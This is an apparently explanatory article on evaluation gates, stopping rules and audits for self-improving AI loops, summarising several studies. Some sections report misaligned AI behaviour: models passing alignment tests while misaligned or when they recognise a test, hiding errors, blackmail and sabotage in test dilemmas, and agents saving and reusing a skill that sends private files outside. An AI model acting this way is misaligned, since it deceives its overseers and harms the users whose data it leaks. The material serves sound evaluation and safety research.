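The two-stage rule takes about 2,200 scored answers per run, compared with about 3,700 for testing every version on 400 tasks, because most versions never reach the second stage. It needs an average of 2.7 confirming runs, each with new tasks. Its final score is still 1.3 points too high, because the loop continues until a confirming run succeeds. An unbiased final score would require another set of tasks. Raising the second mark above 80% would reduce the number of accepted versions that fall below the target.

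The result is different when every round reuses the same 100 tasks. If the scoring error were identical for all versions, the average bias would be close to zero, but nearly half of the runs would still stop below the target because their tasks happened to be easy. Real loops fall between these two cases.

### A target met before the first edit

In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a target in a large experiment. Coding agents wrote programs to control simulated robots and revised them using reports of what went wrong. Each program ran on four training layouts, which the reports covered, and five validation layouts, which the agent never saw. Ten further layouts served only to measure the result.

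Of the runs limited to three versions, 46% stopped because they reached the validation target, and the other 54% ran to the limit. In 36% of these runs, the agent's first program already met the target, so the run ended before any edit. The share of runs that met the target is slightly higher than 46%, because a run that first met it with its third version is counted as having run to the limit.

| Task | Validation target | Three-version runs that stopped on target | Six-version runs that stopped on target |
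|---|---|---|---|
| Route a cable | 11 of 15 steps | 96% | 21% |
| Mesh a gear | 5 of 5 | 92% | 55% |
| Insert a USB-C plug | 5 of 5 | 31% | 19% |
| Hang a wrench | 5 of 5 | 16% | 15% |
| Pack syringes | 9 of 10 | 0% | 0% |

The six-version runs reached the target less often, mainly because most of them lacked the expert-written code that the three-version runs could use.

Five layouts are very few, but how informative they are depends on the task. Programs for meshing a gear usually solved every layout or none, and 68% of the first programs solved all ten measurement layouts. Stopping those runs immediately saved money and lost little. The cable target is less informative. If the 15 results were independent, a program that gets 60% of the steps right would meet the target of 11 about 22% of the time. No cable program completed every step on all ten measurement layouts, so the stopped runs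 still had room to improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results for these two tasks largely measure the first program rather than learning.

The study also combines a target with selection. Whatever ends a run, the run returns the version with the highest validation score, or the earliest such version if there is a tie. That was the unedited program in 70% of the three-version runs. In about half of that 70%, the unedited program had already met the target. In about a third, no version succeeded on any validation layout, so all the versions tied at zero.

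An earlier version of the experiment stopped after two perfect rounds on the training layouts instead. Under this rule, one wrench-hanging run trained on a single layout, repeated four times, stopped with a success rate of only 70% on the measurement layouts. Chen and colleagues then based the stopping decision on validation layouts because the agent was editing its program in response to the training layouts.

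### When the score cannot show whether the work is finished

A target score is useful only if reaching it means the result is good enough. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) describes a task where the score could not show whether a result was good enough. An AI agent tried to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. It tended to settle on the first explanation that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. It still did this after a paragraph was added to its prompt encouraging it to borrow ideas from other fields.

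Nearly all the serious candidates scored within noise of the baseline. In the clearest case, two candidates scored 0.6774 and 0.6767 overall, but the first lowered the accuracy score for boreal forests by 0.086 and the second by only 0.004. A rule that returned the best-scoring version would have chosen the first.

Srinivasan and Paragiri left the decision to stop to a separate program, which monitored the agent and used a second language model to judge the evidence. This program could restart the agent after it had declared itself finished. In one run, it prevented the agent from stopping at a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline. In another, it made the agent try more combinations, but the run still ended with the baseline as its answer.

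These are single runs, so they don't show how often the extra searching helps, and in the second case it produced no better model. The judge was also the same language model as the agent and may miss the same problems. But the boreal result shows a risk of stopping at the noise level. A flat overall score can mean that little is left to gain, or that gains in some regions are cancelling out losses in others. A designer can distinguish these cases by looking at the regional scores, and should do so before ending a run because the average is flat.

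## Gating on a safety or alignment test

Most of the held-out scores so far have measured how well a candidate does its task. A developer can also hold back a test of a property that the loop must not degrade, such as *alignment*, which means that a model pursues what its developers intend. A dangerous model may still pass such a test. AI safety researchers therefore disagree about whether to train models to pass an alignment test or to keep the test out of training and discard the models that fail.

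### The case for discarding failures

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, and one in ten works. The developer's test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model that fails would need only a small change to pass.

If the developer saves the test for the end, discards any model that fails and tries another random idea, half of the models that pass are aligned, compared with 10% of all models. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass, but 90 of the 900 misaligned models also pass.

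The developer could instead change the training objective to penalise failing the test. Training would then adjust each model until it passed, and for a misaligned model the easiest adjustment may be a small change that lets it pass while still misaligned. Nearly every model would pass, but the share that are aligned might stay at 10%. The 10% is a guess about how training behaves, whereas the 50% is a calculation.

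The calculation is the same as for an accuracy pass mark, but the *b*/*p* limit gives no protection here because misaligned models are the usual case.

### What the 50% depends on

The developer has to be able to keep training models until one passes. Only 18% of models pass, so getting one takes an average of 5.6 training runs, and ten runs produce no passing model about one time in seven. If the developer can do only three runs and releases the last model even if it fails, the released model has a 23% chance of being aligned.

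The ideas also have to succeed or fail independently. In practice, the same few people may have thought of them all, and alignment may be easy for every idea or hard for every idea. The table keeps the average success rate at 10% but varies how the ideas are related.

| Chance that an idea works | Aligned, if the first model passes | Aligned, if the developer retries until one passes |
|---|---|---|
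| 10% for each idea, independently | 50% | 50% |
| 20% for all ideas or 0% for all, equally likely | 50% | 35% |
| All ideas work (one chance in ten) or none do | 50% | 10% |

In the last row, unlimited retries remove all the benefit of the test, because something will eventually pass even if no idea works. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned, but this drops to 10% if the pass follows one failure and about 1% if it follows two. A developer should therefore count the failures and trust a pass less the more failures came before it.

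A low success rate also weakens the gate. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of passing models are aligned. With seven independent tests like this, 56% of the models that pass all of them would be aligned. But if aligned models pass each test 90% of the time, the developer would have to train about 118 models on average to get one that passes all seven. A misaligned model that passes one test may also be more likely to pass the others, and then the extra tests add much less.

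Finally, the calculation assumes that one misaligned model in ten passes however long the search continues. Developers use earlier results to choose what to try next, so they gradually collect ideas that help models pass the test, including some that produce misaligned models that pass. If the share of misaligned models that pass rises from 10% to 50%, only 17% of passing models are aligned. Choosing ideas this way still creates much weaker pressure than training against the test, because each finished model gives the developer one result, while training can adjust the model's weights at every step.

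Some models also recognise tests, so a pass may show only how the model behaves when it believes it is being tested.

### The case for training on the test

Training on a test can make the test less informative and still leave the developer better off. The *odds* that a model is aligned are the chance that it is divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a pass:

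odds(aligned | pass) = odds(aligned) × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

All three quantities on the right depend on how the developer trains the model. Training on the test usually lowers the ratio, because more misaligned models learn to pass. But it may also raise the odds that a model is aligned in the first place. Training on the test is better overall if it raises those odds by a larger factor than it lowers the ratio. The table compares four invented cases.

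| Effect of the training method | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned among those that pass | Runs per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test kept out of training | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Training on it only teaches models to pass | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1 |
| Training on it also produces more aligned models | 40% | 100% | 50% | 57% | 1.4 |
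| The test becomes useless, but most models are aligned | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 1 |

The last two methods outperform the gate and need far fewer runs, which matters when each run is very expensive. A developer with money for only one run may gain more from improving that run than from preserving a test that will probably lead them to discard it.

Training on a test is most likely to help early in training. A weak model can't yet fake its answers well, so training it to pass may change what it aims for. If those aims last as the model becomes more capable, more of the finished models will be aligned, even though a misaligned one could by then pass easily.

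A badly chosen test can make the released model more likely to be misaligned. If training rewards models for reporting few mistakes, it penalises a model that reports its small errors and favours one that hides them. Misaligned models may then pass the test more often than aligned ones. In that case, the developer would do better to release the first model than to wait for one that passes.

We can't tell which case applies just from knowing that a failing misaligned model is close to a passing one. A small added penalty changes little if the rest of the training objective already pushes strongly towards one of them. The answer depends on how the objective scores these models throughout training, and nobody knows those numbers for a real model.

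Picking another idea at random after each failure also wastes information, because the test results are evidence about which ideas work. Suppose each idea either always works or never does, and the test's errors are independent from one model to the next. If a model passes, the developer can train a second one with the same idea and accept the idea only if that model passes too. This takes about 13 runs on average instead of 5.6, but 90% of the accepted ideas work instead of 50%.

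However, the extra runs help much less if the test's errors come from the idea itself. If one bad idea in ten reliably produces models that pass the test anyway, those models will pass a second time too. The share then stays at about half, and catching these models takes a different kind of test.

A developer with several tests can use some to choose between training methods and reserve the best ones for the final decision. Some measures of good behaviour are always part of the training objective, because ordinary training rewards answers that human or AI judges approve of. The reserved tests should resemble these training signals as little as possible, because a model that has learned to satisfy a training signal may also pass a test that closely resembles it.

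### Training on cases like the test

An experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is relevant to both sides of this argument. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to make Claude Sonnet 4 misbehave less in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained the model on different sets of examples and measured how often it still misbehaved.

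| Training examples | Size, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| The assistant behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics in the responses | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| The assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

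Training on similar dilemmas brought the test result close to zero but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such dilemmas, also reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

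In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so they differ much more from the test. Training on them matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did better on an older version of the audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its written principles, misbehaviour was 19%.

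The results support holding back a test, because the separate audits showed that the first kind of training had mostly fixed the symptom. They also partly support the opposing case, because the advice examples improved the model's behaviour, which discarding bad models cannot do. The study didn't compare either method with a gate. The researchers used the dilemma results to choose among many versions of the training data, so the audit is better evidence of a real improvement than the lowest rates in the table. The model's original training data at least couldn't have included the dilemmas, because it predated their publication.

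### Algorithms that may return nothing

In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed building a safety gate into the learning algorithm itself. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of unwanted behaviour, *g*, for which any value above zero is unacceptable, and a maximum probability of failure, δ. If *a*(*D*) is what the algorithm returns when trained on data *D*, the requirement is

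Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

A simple version, which UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* sets out as a tutorial from the University of Massachusetts, works as follows:

1. It divides the data into candidate data and safety data.
2. It uses the candidate data to choose a single solution that should perform well and also pass the safety test.
3. It uses the safety data to check, with the required confidence, that *g* is not above zero for that solution.
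4. It returns the solution if the check succeeds, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose a candidate may cause harm in at most 10% of cases, and δ is 5%. A candidate causes harm in 5% of 100 safety cases. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 5 + 12.2 = 17.2% on its true harm rate, so the algorithm returns nothing. With 600 cases and the same observed rate, the limit falls to 10% and the candidate passes. With only 100 cases, even a candidate that caused no harm would fail this test, although an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes would put its limit at about 3%. The choice of statistical test therefore affects how often the algorithm finds an answer.

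According to UMass' *AI Safety*, an algorithm must be able to return nothing because the user's requirements may be impossible to satisfy together, or there may be too little data for the required confidence. Using more of the data for the safety test makes the test more precise but leaves less for finding a good candidate. In its example code, UMass' *Safety Test* uses 40% of the data to find candidates and 60% to test safety, and calls this split arbitrary.

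Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on data from 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of about 0.3 grade points between the average errors. The Seldonian algorithms met their requirement to keep this gap within 0.05 with roughly 95% probability.

In another test, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with diabetes. The standard algorithm penalised low blood sugar in its objective, yet often proposed doses that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials. It kept the original treatment until it had enough evidence, and could safely improve on that treatment with one to five months of data. Here the gate worked better than the penalty, though partly because the standard algorithm always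 returned its best guess, however little data it had.

The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe solution, but not the share of returned solutions that are unsafe. Suppose nine in ten candidates are unsafe, and the test passes 5% of those and half of the safe ones. The algorithm then returns an unsafe solution 4.5% of the time, which is within the limit, but 47% of the solutions it returns are unsafe. The guarantee also covers only one attempt, so δ has to be divided among repeated attempts.

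Candidate selection in these algorithms deliberately aims to pass the safety test. This does no harm because *g* measures the unwanted behaviour itself, with sampling error, and the safety data are new. Training on an alignment test seems similar, but it is harmful because passing the test is only a sign of alignment, so a model that has learned to fool the test will also fool it on new questions. Thomas and colleagues also state that their framework doesn't prevent harms the user never considered.

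### When a gate rejects every improvement

Instructions for a language model often include requirements that the main score doesn't measure, such as an output format. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, fixed their hypotheses in advance and tested GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, which improves prompts through written feedback. The original prompt required the model to answer questions in JSON, cite its sources, keep answers to 20 words and say when the text didn't contain an answer. The main score measured only whether answers were correct.

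After each run, a gate checked up to three of the best prompts on 150 validation questions and 50 unanswerable ones. A prompt passed only if net violations did not increase for any requirement. On HotpotQA, where questions require information from several passages, all 21 optimised prompts failed and the gate returned the original prompt in all nine runs. Without a gate, accuracy had risen from 19% to between 41% and 54%, so returning the original gave up the entire gain. On SQuAD 2.0, which uses single passages, the gate returned the original in four of nine runs.

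The rule was too strict for the size of the test. In three HotpotQA runs, the original prompt failed when Han and Kim retested it, because one or two answers had changed. If an equally good prompt has an independent 30% chance of one extra violation on each of four requirements, it passes all four checks only 24% of the time. A small allowance for noise on each requirement would avoid many of these rejections.

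Most of the rejections on HotpotQA, however, were caused by truncated responses. The optimised prompts made the model write out its reasoning before the JSON, and the experiment capped responses at 200 tokens. Between 14% and 47% of responses ended before the answer appeared, and the checker counted each as violating every requirement that applied to its content. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, no responses were cut short. Violations of the citation, length and abstention rules either fell or rose by at most half a point overall, and accuracy rose to between 55% and 64%.

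The gate correctly rejected these prompts for breaking requirements under the 200-token limit, but its yes-or-no result did not show that one setting caused nearly all the violations. A designer should check what went wrong in the rejected candidates before concluding that the optimiser has failed.

Han and Kim also tried enforcing the requirements during the search. They gave any answer that broke one a score of zero and sent the optimiser a description of the violation. They call this an in-loop gate, but it changes the search score, so it is closer to training on the test. The table shows results on HotpotQA with the 200-token limit.

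| Optimiser | Correct answers: ordinary search | Requirements enforced | Valid JSON only: ordinary search | Requirements enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 53.6% | 47.4% | 19.2% | 73.7% |
| TextGrad | 51.7% | 37.7% | 63.6% | 78.4% |
| MIPROv2 | 40.6% | 18.6% | 32.7% | 9.5% |

GEPA and TextGrad found prompts that met the format requirement much more often and kept part of the gain in accuracy, whereas the final gate had lost all of that gain. Here, training on the requirement worked better than filtering at the end, probably because a simple program can check the format and is hard to fool. MIPROv2 returned the original prompt in all six runs with enforced requirements, and Han and Kim didn't establish why. The original prompt broke the format rule on more than 90% of questions, usually by adding formatting marks around the JSON, so the search started from a score close to zero.

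These searches are small, with one to ten prompts per run and a single model answering the questions. They show how a strict rule can fail, but not how often a well-designed requirement gate would fail.

### When a gate admits harmful skills

A gate on task success can let harm through because completing a harmful task also counts as success. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied agents that save procedures from past tasks as reusable skills. In one example, a user asks an agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save the script as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent follows the saved skill and sends the files again.

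Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method. In each run, the agent alternated between malicious tasks and related harmless ones, then did three harmless tasks in a new session where only its saved skills remained. Learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. Agents saved unsafe skills in all 21 combinations and caused harm in the new session in 15. When they replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, so most of that harm came from what the agents had learned on malicious tasks.

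One of the methods, SKILLOPT, has a gate that accepts an edit only if it raises the validation score. In this experiment, the score for a malicious task rewarded completing its harmful goal, so the gate could accept an edit because it made the agent better at doing harm. Harm on malicious tasks rose by 3 to 23 points with three of the four agents that used SKILLOPT and fell by 9 points with the fourth. But by the study's main measure, SKILLOPT caused no harm in the new session with any agent. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that the gate can accept harmful edits than that those edits cause lasting damage.

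Mao and colleagues then compared ways of checking skills, using two other learning methods on one agent. Their system SafeEvolve uses a language model to find and remove unsafe steps in each new skill, and later retires skills that lead to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, keeps a repair only if the skill still works on harmless tasks. The table shows results for the new session.

| Check on saved skills | Tasks that loaded an unsafe skill | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
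|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Checking usefulness alone removed more than half of the harm and gave the highest completion rate, but it left most of the unsafe skills in use. SafeEvolve greatly reduced how often the agent loaded them. Its further reduction in harm, from 8.0% to 4.0%, is less certain because it is a difference of only six tasks out of the 150 in each row. SafeEvolve also isn't a strict gate, since a skill it can't repair still enters the library with a warning attached.

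A loop that learns from users' tasks therefore needs a measure of harm that is separate from its measure of success and has its own pass mark, because a combined score would let a large gain in usefulness offset an increase in harm. The harm test should include harmless requests made after the loop has learned from risky ones, because the script in the example looks like a success when the agent first saves it and does damage only when someone uses it again.

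## Checking the gain that a gated loop reports

Suppose an instruction-rewriting loop submits 40 candidates to its gate and accepts six, and the held-out score rises from 70% to 81% by the end of the run. The 11-point gain may be real, but the loop has used that score for 40 decisions. Checking the gain requires the full record of the run, some tasks that the loop never used and, ideally, a second run.

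### What the record should contain

| Entry | What a reader can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Every candidate submitted to the gate, including rejected ones | The pass rate, and how many chances luck had |
| The acceptance rule and the date someone fixed it | Whether the pass mark came before or after the scores |
| Everything the proposer saw | How much it could learn about the held-out tasks |
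| The tasks behind each ranking, acceptance and stopping decision | Which tasks remain unused |
| Each version's result on each task | Wins, losses and the uncertainty of the gain |
| Abandoned and restarted runs | Whether this run is the best of several |

A list of accepted changes is not enough without the number submitted, because six acceptances from eight submissions mean something different from six from 400. Exact dates and times also help. Hu and Tang report that they last changed the written plan for their main study at 15:54 and started the first run at 16:07. They also disclose that they wrote the analysis script ten minutes later, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished.

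### How many changes luck would let through

If all 40 candidates are worthless and each has a 5% chance of passing, the gate will accept 40 × 0.05 = 2 of them on average. A run with two acceptances is therefore no evidence of improvement. The gate would accept six or more only about 1% of the time if each test used fresh tasks, so some of the six changes in the example are probably real improvements, though one or two may not be.

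The expected number depends heavily on the rule. In the last two rows of this table, each candidate differs from the incumbent on 20 tasks.

| Gate | Acceptances expected from 40 worthless candidates |
|---|---|
| 5% test on fresh tasks | 2 |
| Must beat the highest score so far, always on the same tasks | 3.3 |
| More wins than losses on fresh tasks | 16 |
| At least as many wins as losses on fresh tasks | 24 |

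The second row uses a formula from *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026). If no candidate is better than the starting version and the scoring errors are independent, the first candidate has a one-in-two chance of outscoring it, the second has a one-in-three chance of setting a new record, and so on. The expected number of acceptances is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1), which is only 6.5 after 1,000 candidates. Real candidates share some of their errors, so this is only a rough reference.

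### A worked example

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) gives enough detail to try these checks. Its loop improves an agent that answers questions about long chat histories, mostly by adding advice to the agent's prompt. Each of five runs drew 50 search questions and 100 held-out questions from the same pool of 500. A candidate change first had to reduce the targeted type of failure on the search questions without lowering overall accuracy. The gate then accepted the change if it did not lower held-out accuracy.

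| Run | Candidates | Rejected before the gate | Rejected by the gate | Accepted | Final held-out gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Seed 11 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Seed 23 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Seed 5 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Seed 101 | 14 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 44 | 28 | 2 | 14 | – |

Of the 44 candidates, one failed a code check and 27 failed on the search questions. The other 16 reached the gate, and 14 of them (88%) passed.

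The gate rejected too few candidates to have done much of the filtering. The *b*/*p* limit applies to good candidates as well as bad ones, so a gate that passes 88% of submissions can make good candidates at most 1.14 times as common among accepted changes as among submissions. If the accepted changes were good, that was mostly because of the proposer and the search questions. Nakajima points out that few rejections also mean the gate put little selection pressure on the held-out score.

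The high pass rate is weak evidence that the candidates were good, because this gate is easy to pass. The final versions differed from the starting ones on 9 to 13 of the 100 held-out questions. A change with no real effect that alters 12 answers would pass 61% of the time, and one that lowers true accuracy by 2 points would pass 38% of the time. Sixteen changes with no effect would therefore produce about ten acceptances. The 14 observed are more than chance would usually produce, but candidates in the same run share questions and build on each other, so they aren't 16 independent trials.

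The final results are stronger evidence. Across the five runs, the final versions gained 43 answers and lost 13. But the runs drew their questions from one pool, and only the seed 5 gain remains significant after a correction for five tests. That run had already used its held-out questions for four acceptances. Nakajima also repeated the runs with a smaller model as the proposer. Three of the repeats gained 11, 9 and 6 points, about the same as the original runs, and the other two accepted nothing. They used the same questions, so they can't rule out a lucky draw of questions.

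In an earlier run on a different split, accuracy rose by 18 points on the search questions but only 4 on the held-out ones. The gate accepted the whole change, and the held-out questions only showed that its benefit was smaller, although Nakajima credits the gate with keeping out the overfitted part of the gain. Even the 4 points may be partly noise, since Nakajima estimates that accuracy varies by 2 to 4 points between evaluations. The run saved only the overall held-out gain, so nobody can count the wins and losses behind it.

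### Acceptances within the noise

The seed 101 run shows what can happen when a gate requires a gain of zero or more. Five of its six accepted changes edited the prompt:

| Accepted prompt change | Measured held-out gain, in points | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Second | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Third | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| Fourth | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Fifth | 1 | 7 | 6 |

The run ended 1 point above its starting accuracy. Nakajima reports this final result instead of the 9-point peak, which avoids picking the best moment after the fact. The proposed remedy is a margin of about 2 points and a rule that stops the run when gains level off. The margin alone would have blocked three of the five changes.

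The figures also suggest that the gate may have compared each candidate with something close to the starting version. The last change's gain, wins and losses are identical to those of the whole run measured against its starting version. The same is true of seed 5, where both show 10 points, 11 wins and 1 loss. Nakajima states that earlier changes stayed in place during each comparison, but also that accuracy before each step stayed near 79% throughout seed 101. If accuracy did stay there, the accepted gains were not carrying over, and the gate could accept a change that undid an earlier improvement. Per-question results for every step would show whether the gains carried over.

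### Scoring the first and last versions on unused tasks

An audit set gives a direct estimate of the gain:

1. Before the run, set the audit tasks aside and check them for duplicates.
2. After the run has settled on a version to return, score that version and the starting version on these tasks.
3. Count wins and losses, and report the gain with its standard error.
4. Don't use the result to choose a different version.

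Tasks with different identifiers can still be identical. Hu and Tang found 12 questions in their TREC audit set whose exact text also appeared in the pool the loops drew from. Removing those questions barely changed the results.

Hu and Tang tested small audit sets by comparing the sets' estimates of the gain with the gain measured on 300 other unused items. In the table, "typical error" means the root-mean-square error, in points.

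| Items used for selection | Average error of the loop's own reported gain | Its typical error | Typical error with 32 audit items | With 64 | With 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +10.8 | 15.5 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| 64 | +6.1 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| 256 | +1.8 | 4.7 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

For loops that selected on 16 items, scoring both versions on 64 audit items removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This took 128 answers, a tenth of the number the loop had used on its candidates. But the real gain in these runs averaged 6.2 points, so the remaining error was nearly as large as the gain.

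The bottom row shows that the score from a small audit set can be less accurate than the loop's own score. With 256 selection items, the loop's score was slightly too high on average, but a 64-item audit had a larger typical error because it was noisier. Like a gate, an audit needs a few hundred items to distinguish a gain of a few points from noise.

In the example with a reported gain of 11 points, suppose the final version has 12 wins and 6 losses on 64 audit tasks. The audited gain is 9.4 points, with a standard error of 6.5. The 95% interval runs from about −3 to 22 points, so this audit neither confirms the reported gain nor rules it out. Averaging the gain over eight independent runs, each with its own audit tasks, would reduce a typical error of 5.7 points per run to about 2 points.

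If no unused tasks are left, the loop's logs allow a rough correction. Hu and Tang shrank each accepted candidate's lead over the others in its round, using the formula for how much luck is expected to raise the winner's score. With 16 selection items, this reduced the average bias to 0.7 points, but the typical error was still 10.7 points, and the average for a single model-task pair could be off by as much as 8.5 points.

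New tasks also don't correct a fault in the grader. Suppose the loop's grader favours long answers, and the final version gains 6 undeserved points by writing longer ones. Chen and colleagues show that if the audit's grader has half this bias, the audited gain will be 3 points too high, however many tasks the audit contains. A grader from another model family may not be enough, because different models can share a bias. Checking some of the answers with a program or human experts is safer.

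### Auditing a shortlist

When a run ends with several finalists, SIREN, a method that Zhang and colleagues propose in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, can estimate how well choosing among them works. It freezes the shortlist and makes ten random half-and-half splits of a pool of tasks that the search never used. In each split, scores on one half set a weight for each finalist, and scores on the other half give the weighted average performance. SIREN then averages the ten results and calculates a confidence interval that accounts for the selection step.

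Zhang and colleagues compared tuned prompts with default ones in 176 combinations of subject, tuning method, model and budget. Taking the highest score on the whole pool correctly identified which was better in 109 cases, compared with 167 for SIREN.

The comparison favours SIREN because the "right answer" came from SIREN's own weighting rule, which gave a prompt only about 11% more weight than one that scored 10 points lower. Someone who plans to deploy only the top scorer should replace the weighted average in each split with the winner's score on the other half.

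### Evaluating a system that has not changed

Another way to check a reported gain is to evaluate the same system twice and see how much it seems to improve. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this with the language model Qwen3-8B. On 200 mathematics problems, with one answer per problem and no random sampling, the unchanged model appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. Most of the variation came from the server processing many requests together. Sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed results from 16 to 4.

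They also tested a common measure of new abilities, which counts problems that a model never solved before training but solved at least once afterwards. The unchanged model had failed 25 competition problems in all 128 attempts. In a second set of 128 attempts, it solved seven of them once each, so the measure gave a 28% rate of new abilities without any training.

Requiring two correct answers brought the rate to zero in that comparison, but with the same requirement the rate averaged 5.8% over 110 comparisons of the model with itself. A single control run can therefore be misleading too. Xu and colleagues found that four evaluations of the unchanged model were too few for a stable estimate of this measure, but nine were enough.

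Three runs of the same self-training method on the same data changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. In another comparison, the most effective method looked the most destructive because its model had learned to write longer answers, and the length limit cut off 65.3% of them, up from 16.5%. Xu and colleagues used their own versions of published methods and only one family of models, so their results show how these measurements can fail but not how many published gains are false.

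The simplest version of this control is to submit copies of the incumbent to the gate, with new answers each time, and count how many pass. This measures only random variation in the answers, so it doesn't account for edits that happen to suit particular tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest a fuller control, which is to run the whole loop with shuffled feedback so that it has nothing useful to learn.

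### Spending the same budget without the loop

A loop can also appear to improve a system when the real benefit comes from making more attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, studied loops that rewrite an agent's *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around its model. They gave each method five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and averaged the results over three models.

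| Method | Tasks solved without access to test results | Tasks solved in at least one attempt, with test results |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Starting harness, five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Starting harness, revising each attempt | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Rewriting the harness | 67.4% | 79.0% |

When test results were available, rewriting the harness seemed to add about 11 points over a single attempt. Five separate attempts with the original harness added more.

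Wang and colleagues then checked whether the new harnesses worked on other tasks. They used 45 tasks for the search, ten to choose the best harness and 34 for the final test. The average test score was 63.2% both before and after the search. The three models' scores changed by +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points, or at most about one attempt in 68. This gives no evidence of a reusable improvement, but a test this small could easily miss a gain of a few points. Ten tasks are also very few for choosing a harness.

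Rewriting the harness did help on long games. With Claude Opus 4.8, it averaged 77.5 on 25 ARC-AGI-3 games, compared with 43.3 for revising attempts with a fixed harness on the same budget. The loop adapted a harness to each game separately, so these scores show a benefit only on games it had practised.

### How often published studies make these checks

Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving AI systems, including 90 that describe their own system as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 60% tested the result on tasks that had played no part in selection, and 22% evaluated two or more complete runs on tasks separate from development. A language model did most of the initial coding of the studies. In a random sample that people checked, the figures were 45% and 14%. The counts include only checks that the papers report, so some studies may have included checks that were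 not reported.

Hu and Tang also cite Arce's (2026) review of 41 papers, *Most self-improving LLM-agent papers fail two or more evaluation traps*, which found that studies commonly omit controls needed to support their conclusions.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|
| The report lists accepted changes but not submissions | Get the full log and calculate how many worthless candidates would have passed |
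| Nearly every submission passes | Work out how often a change with no effect would pass, and submit copies of the incumbent |
| Few submissions pass, and the rule keeps the highest score so far | Compare the number accepted with 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1) |
| Late acceptances have almost as many losses as wins | Compare the final version with earlier accepted ones on fresh tasks, then measure the chosen version on another unused set |
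| The pass mark or stopping rule changed during the run | Compare the dates with the score log, and repeat the run with the rule fixed in advance |
| The reported gain comes from the tasks the gate used | Score the first and last versions on an audit set |
| The same grader marks the gate tasks and the audit tasks | Have a program or human experts regrade a sample |
| The result comes from one run | Repeat the whole loop at least twice more and report every result |
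| The only comparison is one attempt by the starting version | Give the starting version the same number of attempts |
| Answers became much longer | Count how many hit the length limit, and repeat the test with a higher one |
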